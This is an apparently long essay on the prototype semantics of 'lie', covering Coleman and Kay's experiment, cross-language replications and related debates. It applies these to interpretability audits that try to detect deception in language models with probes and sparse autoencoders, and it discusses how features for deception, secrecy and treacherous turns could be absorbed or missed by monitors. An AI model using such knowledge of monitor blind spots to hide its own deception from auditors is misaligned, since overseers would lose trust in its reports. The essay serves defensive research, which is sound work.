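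Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis measured family resemblance in 1975 by asking people to list the attributes of 20 items in each of six categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles. An item scored higher when more of the other items in its category shared its attributes. Few attributes belonged to every item in a category. People also rated the highest-scoring items as the best examples of their category. For furniture, chairs were among the highest and telephones were near the bottom. The best examples are the category's prototype, and on this view other items belong to the category because they resemble it. Evans and Green (2006), in *Categorisation*, trace the influence of Rosch's work on cognitive semantics, the school of linguistics that George Lakoff helped to build.

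Geeraerts (2006) argues in *Prototype Theory* that prototype theorists do not reject components of meaning, because nobody can describe a meaning without breaking it into parts. Attacks on Katz and Fodor's approach gave the impression that they did. For example, Charles Fillmore, an early defender of prototypes, called it a "checklist theory" of meaning. The two sides can therefore agree on the components of "lie" and still disagree about how those components combine.

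### Coleman and Kay's eight stories

Linda Coleman and Paul Kay applied the idea to "lie" in *Prototype Semantics* (1981). They proposed that a prototypical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive the hearer. Each element can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and Coleman and Kay wrote one story for each. *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie* (Adha, 2023) reprints the stories and their mean scores. The table lists the stories from most to least lie-like, and its last column contains the predictions of a simple formula given below.

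| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | Mean score | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moe has eaten Juliet's cake and says he hasn't | + | + | + | 6.96 | 6.6 |
| Katerina says she is sick to avoid a test, and finds out that she really is | − | + | + | 5.16 | 5.6 |
| Schmallowitz tells his hostess that a dismal party was terrific, not expecting her to believe it | + | + | − | 4.70 | 5.1 |
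| Superfan calls in sick on the day of a big game, after his boss told him to have a good excuse, and turns out to have food poisoning | − | + | − | 4.61 | 4.1 |
| Pigfat, off to play pool, tells his mother he is going by the candy store, not knowing that it has moved | + | − | + | 3.66 | 4.0 |
| Mary, asked if she has seen her ex-boyfriend, says truthfully that he has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him last night | − | − | + | 3.48 | 3.0 |
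| A nurse mixes up two charts and tells the doctor the wrong operation | + | − | − | 2.97 | 2.5 |
| John says truthfully that someone else stepped on the golf ball | − | − | − | 1.06 | 1.5 |

For each story, the 71 participants, all native speakers of American English, answered "lie", "not a lie" or "can't say", then said how sure they were that most other people would agree. Coleman and Kay combined the two answers into a score from 1 (very sure it was not a lie) to 7 (very sure it was), with 4 for "can't say".

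They discarded four people, leaving 67, though some later accounts give 68. The means fit 67 better. If everyone answered every question, whole-number scores from 67 people can produce all eight means, but scores from 68 people can't produce 4.70, 4.61 or 3.48. With 68 people, for example, a total score of 319 gives a mean of 4.69 and a total of 320 gives 4.71.

In 19 pairs of stories, one story has every element of the other and at least one more. The prototype account predicts that the story with more elements will seem more of a lie. Most participants scored it higher in all 19 pairs, and the result was significant at the .01 level in 18 of them. These figures come from the paper's conclusion, as quoted on a Japanese blog about the history of English (hellog's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016)).

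Coleman and Kay then ranked the elements in two ways, and false belief came first both times, followed by intent and then falsity. Among the stories with only one element, the one with false belief scored highest (4.61), followed by intent (3.48) and falsity (2.97). Among the stories missing only one element, the one without false belief scored lowest (3.66), followed by the one without intent (4.70) and the one without falsity (5.16).

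People were judging whether each statement was a lie, but an auditor is usually interested in deception more broadly. Mary deliberately misleads her boyfriend and the nurse makes an innocent mistake, yet their scores differ by only half a point. A detector that perfectly reproduced people's use of "lie" would hardly distinguish the two cases.

### Scoring a lie by adding up its elements

The simplest way to combine the elements is to add a fixed amount to the score for each one present. The four stories in which the speaker believes the statement is false average 5.36, and the other four average 2.79, so false belief adds about 2.6 points. The same subtraction gives about 1.5 for intent and 1.0 for falsity. To match the overall average, a story with no elements must be given a score of 1.5. The predicted score for Katerina's story, which has false belief and intent, is then 1.5 + 2.6 + 1.5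 = 5.6, compared with an observed score of 5.16.

This sum puts all eight stories in the right order. Its largest error is about half a point, and it accounts for about 93 per cent of the variance between the eight means. Fitting four numbers to eight scores makes any formula look more accurate than it is, but the result is still better than one might expect for such a contested word. Belief dominates in English, with a weight of 2.6, slightly more than the other two weights combined.

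The fit hides how oddly the effect of falsity varies with the other two elements. Adding falsity raises a story's score by 1.9 points when neither of the other elements is present and by 1.8 when both are, but by only 0.1 or 0.2 when just one is. Each combination has only one story, so other differences between the stories are a more likely explanation than falsity actually working this way. Turri and Turri make this criticism in *The Truth about Lying*, and add that participants knew the purpose of the study and that the study did not control for the order of the stories or for a tendency to agree.

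The coding of Superfan's story is the most doubtful. Coleman and Kay treated it as having no intent to deceive, presumably because the boss could see through the excuse in advance. But someone who calls in sick to watch a game seems to be trying to deceive his employer, or at least to put a false excuse on record. When Adha ran the experiment in Hungary, some participants cited the character's intentions to explain their answers to this story. If English speakers read it that way too, part of the weight attributed to false belief belongs to intent.

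Average judgements can also fit a sum of elements even if no individual adds them up. Suppose half of people call a statement a lie whenever the speaker believes it is false, 30 per cent whenever the speaker means to deceive, and 20 per cent whenever it is false. The share who say "lie" is then exactly 0.5 for false belief, plus 0.3 for intent to deceive, plus 0.2 for falsity, even though each person applies a strict definition. Researchers would need individual answers to distinguish this from a graded concept. A language model trained on the writing of all these people might learn their average, or it might learn several definitions and when each is likely to apply.

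### What a weighted sum can and can't separate

A single direction can compute a weighted sum. Suppose a model has a direction for each of the three elements, all of length 1 and at right angles. A probe made of 1.0 times the direction for falsity, 2.6 times the one for false belief and 1.5 times the one for intent will give Katerina's story a score of 4.1, or 5.6 after adding the starting value. A single dictionary feature could also use this sum and, with a suitable constant in its encoder, would be inactive for the nurse, barely active for Superfan and strongly active for Moe.

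So graded judgements don't count against a single "lie" direction. A single direction is ruled out only when a category is what psychologists call not linearly separable, meaning that no weighted sum can separate its members from non-members.

Insincerity is an example. Suppose that a seller can say that a car's brakes are sound or that they are faulty, and can believe either. Let *s* be 1 if she says they are sound and 0 if she says they are faulty, and let *u* be 1 or 0 in the same way for what she believes. She is insincere when exactly one of the two numbers is 1. A weighted sum *ps* + *qu* that exceeds a threshold *t* only when she is insincere would have to satisfy four conditions:

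- *p* > *t*, because she says "sound" and believes "faulty"
- *q* > *t*, because she says "faulty" and believes "sound"
- 0 ≤ *t*, because she sincerely says "faulty"
- *p* + *q* ≤ *t*, because she sincerely says "sound"

From the top two lines, *p* + *q* is more than 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *p* + *q* is more than *t*, which contradicts the last line.

"Believed false" is a mismatch between what someone says and what they believe, and no weighted sum of those two facts can detect it. In Coleman and Kay's data, this element had the most influence on whether people called a statement a lie. A network can compute the mismatch because its layers include nonlinear steps, and a later layer could then represent the result as a direction. An auditor might therefore find no lie direction in an early layer, even if the model has one in a later layer.

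People also seem able to learn categories that a weighted sum can't separate. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins asked people to learn to sort eight objects that varied in three ways, such as size, colour and shape, which gives the same eight combinations as Coleman and Kay's stories. One category was a family resemblance, such as everything with at least two of the properties large, black and triangular. Another consisted of black triangles and white squares, which no weighted sum of the properties can separate from white triangles and black squares. People learned the second kind faster. Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues found in 2013 that this advantage depended partly on telling people to look for a rule, so it may reflect deliberate reasoning more than ordinary concepts.

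In 1981, Douglas Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel tested this more directly, using artificial categories matched in other respects. People found the linearly separable ones no easier to learn. Results for everyday categories are more mixed. In 2004, Wim Ruts, Gert Storms and James Hampton compared pairs of related categories by placing their members in a space according to shared features. A weighted sum could perfectly separate the natural kinds, but not several pairs of artefacts.

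"Lie" is neither a natural kind nor an artefact, so these results don't settle the question for lies. Coleman and Kay's scores give no sign that people do more than add up the features of a lie once they know what the speaker believes and intends. The difficulty is in the earlier step of working out those beliefs and intentions.

### Does a lie have to be false?

The low weight that people gave to falsity started a separate dispute. Roughly three-quarters of Coleman and Kay's participants thought Katerina had lied, although what she said was true. Angelo and John Turri doubt that such answers should be taken at face value. They point out that you seem to refute an accusation of lying by showing that what you said was true.

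In an experiment that Turri and Turri published in 2015, participants read a story in which federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so he tells them she is at the grocery store, where she happens to be. Asked a yes-or-no question, 78 per cent of participants said he had lied. When Jacob instead told the agents something false that he believed, only 8 per cent said so.

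These results favour the view that belief is what counts, but Turri and Turri suspected that people were answering from Jacob's point of view, or calling him a liar because they disapproved of him. They gave new participants options that separated the attempt from the result. In one version, 88 per cent chose "He tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie." In another, 10 per cent said he had actually lied, compared with 90 per cent when Mary was somewhere else.

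Alex Wiegmann, Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann replied in 2016 that the new options were confusing. They argued that people who think lying depends only on belief will find it hard to imagine trying to lie and failing, and may take the question to be about whether Jacob managed to say something false. When they added to each option that Jacob's words turned out to be true, 81 per cent said he had lied. Adha reports that the figure fell to 58 per cent when the three researchers drew people's attention to the objective truth.

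They also ran a check with promises, described in Szutta (2024), *Does lying necessarily involve stating falsehoods?* In it, a man makes a promise and doesn't keep it. Given a similar pair of options, most people said he had tried to make a promise and failed, although he had plainly made one. This result makes it difficult to trust the same format for lies.

*Lying, Fast and Slow* (Turri and Turri, 2021) reports five more experiments. In one, Karen wrongly believes that her children have swum in a neighbour's pool, and she tells him that they haven't. Given plain options, 67 per cent of people said that she lied. The figure was 26 per cent when the options were that she "thinks she lied" and did, or thinks so but didn't. A follow-up with the same story suggests that the wording again lowered the figure. Of 266 people who chose "thinks she lied but did not actually lie", 58 per cent said,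 when asked how to classify their own answer, that Karen did lie. Telling people to answer from their own perspective and use all the facts made no difference, as 73 per cent said she lied with or without this instruction.

For most English speakers, then, a lie doesn't have to be false. Szutta takes up an intuitive example from the philosopher Neri Marsili, in which a man who thinks he has 20 lire in his pocket says that he hasn't got 15, unaware that some coins have just fallen through a hole. It would be strange to have to count the remaining coins before deciding whether he was lying.

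But the other experiments by Turri and Turri show that falsity does matter, and they don't depend on the disputed wording:

- After at least 30 seconds' thought, 94 per cent of participants attributed a lie when the statement was false and 58 per cent when it was true.
- People took about 1.3 seconds to judge the false statements and 1.5 seconds to judge the true ones.
- Asked to describe a deceptive statement in a single word, 58 per cent used "lie" or a related word if it was false, and 20 per cent if it was true.
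- People who read that a speaker was "lying" inferred that what she said was false.

Earlier research found that people classify typical members of a category faster and draw stronger conclusions from them. Turri and Turri think the best-supported interpretation may be that "lie" is a prototype concept with falsity as a central element. This seems right, though "central" overstates falsity's role in the English concept if Coleman and Kay's weights are roughly correct.

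The dispute matters to auditors because a probe can score perfectly by detecting falsehood if every lie in its training examples is false and every honest statement is true. Such a probe would flag a model's honest errors and miss a statement like Katerina's, which was true although she believed it was false. Testing a detector therefore requires stories in which the speaker is mistaken about the facts, even though such cases are rare in life.

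### The same elements in other languages

Researchers have repeated Coleman and Kay's experiment with speakers of several other languages, adapting the names and details of the stories. Adha collects the mean scores. Applying the same subtraction to each set gives these weights:

| Word and speakers | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English *lie* | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
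| Arabic *kathaba* (Mecca) | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Spanish *mentira* (Madrid) | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Spanish *mentira* (Ecuador) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Hungarian *hazugság* | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Russian *lozh'* | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Indonesian *bohong* | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Mandarin *huǎnghuà* | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Belief has the largest weight in the top six rows. In the last two, falsity has the largest weight and belief the smallest. The sum accounts for 76 per cent of the variance between the stories in Ecuador and 95 per cent in Indonesia, with the other groups in between.

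The contrast is clear in individual stories. The nurse's honest mistake scored 2.97 in English, 4.59 in Indonesian and 5.44 in Mandarin. Superfan's excuse, which came true by accident, scored 4.61 in English but 1.63 in Indonesian, barely above the story with none of the elements. Indonesian participants explained that the character really was ill in the end, so what he said matched the facts.

Some of the published rankings are less certain than this broad division. Adha reports that falsity comes second and intent third for Spanish and Russian, but the mean scores for Madrid and Russia suggest the opposite order, and in Ecuador the two are practically tied. For Hungarian, a 2013 study by Vajtai put intent first. *Indonesians do not believe in lying* (Adha, 2020) questions this result because Vajtai explained away the low score of the story with falsity and intent by supposing that readers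 noticed only the falsity. In Adha's later study of 110 Hungarians, belief came first by a wide margin.

Three further studies found that falsity mattered most, but two of them used different methods. In Yoshimura's 1995 Japanese replication, which had few participants, falsity ranked first, belief second and intent third for the word *uso*. Brown studied how Tzeltal-speaking caregivers in Mexico use conventional untruths that nobody expects to be true. She judged falsity the strongest criterion for their word for a lie, and the speaker's belief the weakest. Danziger gave a few of the situations to Mopan Maya speakers in Belize and found that they blamed people for saying something literally false, regardless of what those people believed.

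These results don't show that Indonesian or Mopan speakers overlook what other people believe. Danziger found that Mopan speakers talk about beliefs and desires all the time but don't treat them as relevant to this kind of blame. The words may also be imperfect translations of "lie". An Indonesian dictionary defines *bohong* as not being in accordance with the actual thing, which is close to "untrue", and Japanese speakers use *uso* as an interjection and without implying wrongdoing. Still, the same three elements describe most of the variation in all eight sets of scores.

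If a multilingual model represents lying the way speakers of each language judge it, it might have the same component features in every language but combine them differently for "lie" and *bohong*. A probe fitted to English labels would then weight the speaker's belief too heavily to match Indonesian judgements. An auditor may well want that weighting, since a model's honest mistakes aren't deception in any language, but Indonesian labels would then be poor training data for detecting deception.

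### Wierzbicka's objection

In *'Prototypes save'*, Anna Wierzbicka argues that linguists turn to prototypes as soon as a definition fails, when they should look for a better definition. She doesn't reject prototypes altogether, and her own definition of "bird" mentions that people think of birds as able to fly. But she defines even "game", Wittgenstein's example of family resemblance, as something people do for pleasure over a period of time, with known goals and rules, in a world apart from real life and without knowing how it will turn out.

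On her account, "lie" is a well-defined concept, and polite insincerity merely resembles it. Schmallowitz's score of 4.70 would then measure how much his compliment resembles a lie. This is a fair objection to the method. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, although "odd number" has an exact definition that everybody knows. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke similarly argues, in a critique of Lakoff, that many theories can explain such effects, including the traditional ones they were supposed to refute. Coleman and Kay's scale is particularly open to this objection because it records people's confidence that others would agree, which can vary even if every case either is or isn't a lie.

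In English, the stories that score above the midpoint of 4 are exactly those in which the speaker believes the statement is false, while in Indonesian they are exactly those in which it is actually false. The English and Indonesian words might therefore each have a simple definition, with the other elements affecting only how sure people are. Hungarian and Russian fit this pattern less neatly. Superfan believes his statement is false, but he scores only 3.45 in Hungarian and 3.28 in Russian.

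Wierzbicka's own definition fits these stories badly. It requires the speaker to know that the statement isn't true and to want the hearer to think it is, so Moe is the only liar among the eight. Most of Coleman and Kay's participants thought Katerina was one too. The traditional philosophical definition requires the speaker to believe the statement is false and to intend to deceive, but the statement doesn't have to be false. It covers Moe and Katerina, who have the two highest scores. A definition that requires only a statement the speaker believes is false covers the top four. The definitions therefore set different cutoffs on what seems to be a single scale, and an auditor who could score statements well on that scale could postpone choosing between them.

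### Did Coleman and Kay choose the right elements?

Some critics accept prototypes but think Coleman and Kay described this one incorrectly, even for clear cases. The third element is an obvious weakness because it requires an intent to deceive the hearer without specifying what about. Suppose an Englishman puts on a French accent and jokes that he is the king of France, hoping his listeners will take him for a Frenchman. His statement is false, he believes it is false, and he makes it to deceive them. It has all three elements of a perfect lie, but he isn't lying, because he doesn't want anyone to believe what he said.

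The obvious fix is to require that the speaker intend to deceive the hearer about the statement itself. But that requirement depends on how the components are related, as it did for Anna and Ben, and the three plus signs in the table don't show this.

Eve Sweetser (2012) argues in *The definition of lie*, an essay first published in 1987, that the meaning of "lie" depends on cultural models of how people exchange information. In the simplified model, speakers try to inform their hearers, they have good grounds for what they believe, and their hearers believe them.

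Within that model, a lie can be defined simply as a false statement. If speakers have good grounds for their beliefs, one who says something false must know that it is false. If hearers believe what they are told, that speaker must also expect to create a false belief. The other two elements follow from falsity, so the definition doesn't need to list them. The three elements can occur separately only when the situation departs from the model, and people hesitate over these cases. The nurse lacks good grounds for what she says, and Schmallowitz is being polite instead of informative.

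This account explains some findings that a list of weights does not. Turri and Turri cite research by Strichartz and Burton in which children between the ages of four and seven judged lies almost entirely by whether the statement was true. We would expect this if the children had learned the simplified model but not yet the ways reality departs from it. The account also explains why adults who hear that someone lied assume the statement was false, even though they give falsity little weight when a story spells out the speaker's beliefs.

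Sweetser's account implies that a detector has to identify the kind of exchange. A false sentence in a novel deceives nobody, because the novelist isn't offering information. A weighted sum could allow for this with a large negative weight on "this is fiction", but only if the examples used to fit the weights include some fiction. All eight of Coleman and Kay's stories are about ordinary conversations. Stories like these wouldn't show how to weight fiction, so a probe fitted to them might flag every false statement in a novel.

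## What the mathematics of sparse dictionaries predicts for a concept made of parts

Coleman and Kay's participants judged lies roughly as if they were adding up three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. A language model might represent each element as its own direction. Even then, a sparse autoencoder might not learn a separate feature for each, because it is trained only to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping feature activity low. The dictionary that does this best depends on how often the elements occur together.

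### A feature for the typical lie

Suppose that 70 of 100 texts contain all three elements and the other 30 contain exactly one, ten for each element. The table shows how many activations a dictionary needs to rebuild these texts.

| Elements in the text | Texts | Activations with three component features | Activations after adding "typical lie" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 70 | 210 | 70 |
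| Only "false" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only "believed false" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only "meant to deceive" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 240 | 100 |

The direction for "typical lie" combines the other three, so this one feature can reconstruct a text that contains all three elements. Adding it cuts the total from 240 to 100 without reducing reconstruction accuracy.

A standard encoder can do this. Let F be 1 if the statement is false, B be 1 if the speaker believes it is false, and D be 1 if the speaker intends to deceive, with each 0 otherwise. The "typical lie" feature can use F + B + D − 2, which is positive only when all three are present. The "believed false" feature can use B − ½F − ½D, which is 1 when only B is present and 0 when all three are. This feature now activates in only 10 of the 80 texts in which the speaker believes the statement is false.

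Merging is much less useful when the elements are independent. If each occurs in half the texts regardless of the others, three component features need an average of 150 activations per 100 texts. All three elements occur together in only one text in eight, so adding a "typical lie" feature lowers the total only to 125. A standard encoder can't achieve even that reduction without errors, because the "believed false" feature would have to stay at 1 when only one of the other elements was also present and drop to 0 when both were. No weighted sum plus a constant can do this.

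These totals count active features, but the usual penalty depends on the sum of their strengths, which makes the reduction smaller. Dictionary directions have length 1, so "typical lie" has to activate at √3, or about 1.73, to replace three elements at strength 1. The penalised sum falls from 240 to 151 in the first case and from 150 to 134 in the second.

A sparse dictionary may therefore create a feature for the typical case and leave unusual deceptions to other features. An auditor who watched only the "typical lie" feature would miss the ten texts whose only element is an intent to deceive, such as Mary's misleading truth about her ex-boyfriend. This feature resembles a prototype in some ways, but it isn't graded. Katerina's story, which has two of the three elements, seemed fairly lie-like to English speakers, yet the feature's value for it, F + B + D − 2, is zero.

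The merged feature may not be a mistake. If most texts about lying contain all three elements, the typical lie is arguably a real unit in the data. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post that used artificial data to test whether the penalty leads to combinations instead of the "true" features, had a similar problem. In the comments, one of its authors agreed with a critic that the true features of the first dataset weren't the intended ones.

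### Feature splitting and feature absorption

In the example, "believed false" has undergone feature absorption. The feature looks general, but it is inactive wherever "typical lie" already represents the same element. In a larger dictionary, feature splitting could replace "believed false" with one feature for each combination of elements that includes it.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each of three colours and three shapes, so a blue square activates two features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser but has no feature for "blue".

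Leask and colleagues found signs of such merging in dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Some features in the larger dictionaries were new, and adding them to a smaller dictionary improved its reconstructions. Others repeated information the smaller dictionary already had, and some of these resembled several of its features at once. They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This resembles componential analysis, except that Germany is something people associate with Einstein rather than part of what his name means. An auditor could still use the method to check whether a "typical lie" direction contains "believed false".

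Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that the objective itself causes splitting and absorption. He ignores the limits of the encoder and asks which dictionaries minimise the squared error plus 2λ times the sum of the activation strengths, where λ sets how heavily activity is penalised. He shows that an optimal dictionary never has a feature that activates only when another is active. Every labrador is a dog, so the dictionary can't have both a "labrador" feature and a "dog" feature that activates for every dog. It can have a separate feature for each breed (splitting), or a "labrador" feature and a "dog" feature that is inactive for labradors (absorption). Dorrell treats absorption as a special case of splitting, in which the remaining general feature means "none of the other kinds".

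Dorrell's result counts against finding a single deception feature. Bluffing and deliberately concealing a fault are both always attempts to deceive. If a dictionary has a feature for each, the result implies that a general feature for attempted deception can't also be active in all those cases. Any general feature that remains may activate only for unfamiliar kinds of deception, so an auditor who found it inactive during a bluff couldn't infer whether the model represented the bluff as deceptive.

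Dorrell also gives a test for whether another feature would help. Adding one can reduce the loss whenever any text's reconstruction error is longer than λ. At the optimum, each component activates slightly too weakly, by λ, because this reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. In a large collection where most texts contain none of the elements, a text with one element then has an error of length λ, and a text with all three has an error of length √3λ. A spare feature could therefore usefully represent the combination of all three, however rare it is. With enough features, an optimal dictionary can give every text its own feature.

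*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) suggests that components can also go missing for other reasons. The paper studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. When two concepts mattered for the task, sparse autoencoders tended to learn only the one with the larger effect on the activations, even if the difference was small. They also tended to split a yes-or-no property, which of the two names came first, into many features with no clear meaning. A dictionary might therefore have no clear feature for the speaker's belief if the belief affects the activations less than the topic does.

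### Measurements of absorption in language models

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) first tested absorption on artificial data with four known concepts. A sparse autoencoder with four features recovered the concepts perfectly when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general concept stopped activating whenever both were present, and the direction of the more specific feature became the sum of both concepts' directions. This happened with only one feature per concept, so absorption doesn't require spare features.

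To measure it in real models, the researchers used the first letters of words, because these labels are indisputable. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name a word's first letter. One dictionary had a feature that appeared to mean "starts with S", but on "short" it was inactive and a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe for "starts with S" as the general feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer "S". Removing it had no significant effect once the researchers had taken out the part of its direction that lay along the probe.

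They define the absorption rate for a letter as

absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

A word counts as absorbed if the main features for the letter are all inactive, the probe is right, and a single other feature aligned with the probe has by far the largest effect on the answer. In the worked example, with a perfect probe, the absorption rate for "believed false" would be 70/80, or 87.5 per cent.

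Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, since it doesn't count cases where the main feature is only weakly active or where several features absorb the concept together. They also can't use it after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to another token.

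To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues let a probe use one dictionary feature, then two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases detected, and its maximum is 1.) The letter L had split into one feature for capitals and one for lower case. An auditor can easily handle a split like this by watching both features. Absorption is harder to handle because an auditor can't tell from the general feature that it has exceptions, and Chanin and colleagues warn about this for features meant to track deceptive behaviour.

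The spelling test is far removed from deception, but *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it to families of concepts. It counts a case as full absorption when the main features are practically inactive and another feature accounts for at least 40 per cent of the probe's score. *Tree SAE* (2026) instead tests for merging by averaging each feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour. In the worked example, this average rises from 0 to 0.58 when a "typical lie" feature is added to three component features at right angles to one another. An auditor could calculate the average without labelled lies, but a high value could have causes other than merging.

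Absorption is a property of the dictionary and doesn't change the model's activations, so a linear probe for "believed false" would still score 1 on all 80 relevant texts in the example. In the spelling experiments, no dictionary feature performed as well as a linear probe.

### The atomic theory of features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who had earlier worked out how many concepts a layer can store, gave a more hopeful account of large dictionaries in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They postulate that every text's vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary of M. They also assume that no weighted combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, which makes it possible to recover the weights from the vector. They call the M directions atomic features.

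They prove that this dictionary is the only efficient one if every set of K features occurs together in some texts, with sufficiently varied strengths. No other dictionary can describe every text exactly with fewer than K active features. A dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K active features for some text, and one with M entries and K active features must be the same dictionary with its entries reordered.

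Peng and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and is tempted to invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would also need the word "nosidewalk" to cancel the sidewalk. They would have as many words as someone who used "tree" and "sidewalk", but their descriptions would be longer.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature and rebuild vectors only approximately. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let *p* be the share of texts in which a feature is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features after the m most common. A good enough dictionary of size m recovers any feature for which

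p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the most common features and add rarer ones. If components such as "wants" or "believes" are atomic features, they should appear in smaller dictionaries than "deceives" does, because they occur in many more texts.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/i², where i is its rank, then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers about √(m/C) features. Even if C were 1, that would be only about 360 features in a dictionary of 131,072. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations.

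The researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which a search engine, for example, can use to find similar texts. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the vectors of 90 million texts. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69.4 per cent of the Nemotron directions had a match in every larger dictionary. When the researchers compared features by the texts that activated them rather than by direction, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 per cent.

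They also trained dictionaries on different collections of text, such as one based on Wikipedia and one without it. Any two of these dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the median overlap was 1 per cent and the highest was 15.

### Can general features come back in larger dictionaries?

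Peng and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for a general feature that is active whenever one of its more specific features is. This version predicts that a sufficiently large dictionary will recover both the general feature and the specific ones, so a general feature lost through splitting should return as the dictionary grows further. The table shows this for the "starts with a" feature in the Gemini dictionaries, listing the share of words of each kind on which the feature was active.

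| Dictionary size | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the dictionary with 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the words. The largest dictionary had features for these prefixes and also a general feature that covered nearly all the words. Across prefixes, cities and biological species, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features were best on average at recovering both general and specific categories.

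This is compatible with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary can't keep both, because the two theorems assume different limits on activity. In Dorrell's objective, every activation adds to the penalty, so merging "dog" into "labrador" always lowers it. Peng and colleagues instead allow each text K activations without penalty, so merging helps only when K is too small for everything in the text, by freeing an activation for something else. That may be why Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in dictionaries with a fixed number of active features.

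The experiment supports this explanation. The dictionaries with 512 and 2,048 features could use 32 of them per text, and the largest dictionary could use 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the temporary loss of the "a" feature no longer occurred. An auditor who wants a general deception feature may therefore gain more from allowing more active features per text than from enlarging the dictionary.

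On this view, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had too high a sparsity penalty. Templeton and colleagues found a cluster of similar features for the Golden Gate Bridge and nearby places in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues suggest that each feature's direction combines a part specific to one place with a part that all the features share. The same could be true of the features for secrecy, manipulation and treacherous turns. If so, the general concept of deception might be part of all their directions without having its own feature.

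### Do the elements of a lie vary independently enough?

The recovery principle has two main conditions, and the worked example meets only one. It meets the condition that, for every pair of features, some minimum share of the texts with one must lack the other. Of the 80 texts with "believed false", 70 also contain "false", so one in eight lacks it. When the elements are independent, the share is one in two. Either share satisfies the theorem, although a smaller one can weaken the guarantee. If two elements always occurred together, no method could separate them using those texts.

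The other condition is that the strengths of the active features vary freely. The merged "typical lie" direction works perfectly in the example because all three elements always have strength 1. If their strengths varied independently, no single direction could rebuild every combination. But as Grindrod pointed out, many semantic components seem to be all or nothing. A statement is usually either false or not. So the theorem may apply least well to the components that linguists describe most confidently. The strengths of the features inside a model could still vary, for example with how clearly a text reveals what the speaker believes.

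The elements of deception may also depend on one another logically. Someone who intends to make another person believe something false normally believes it is false. The version of the theorem for general and specific features covers separate families in which one specific feature is active at a time. The elements of deception overlap more than this, since a single lie can involve a statement, a false belief and an intention.

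Elements that often occur together are also harder to measure separately. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the interference between two features as the overlap of their directions multiplied by how often they are active together and by the average product of their strengths. At strength 1, two features with an overlap of 0.1 that occur together in 70 per cent of texts have an interference of 0.07, while two with an overlap of 0.5 that occur together in 1 per cent have an interference of 0.005. An auditor who looked only at the angles between directions would wrongly expect the second pair to interfere more.

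Even if the theorem applies, it doesn't establish that "believed false" is an atomic feature. The hierarchies that Peng and colleagues extracted include features for jazz and for John Coltrane, so an "atomic" feature here need not be simple in the linguists' sense. A dictionary of semantic components could satisfy the postulate, and so could one with a single feature for "lie", as Fodor's atomism predicts.

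The use of embedding models also limits what the results imply for auditing. These models don't write replies, so they never deceive a user. The single vector they produce for a text probably reflects its subject matter more than what any one speaker believes. Peng and colleagues say the natural next test is on the internal activations of language models.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

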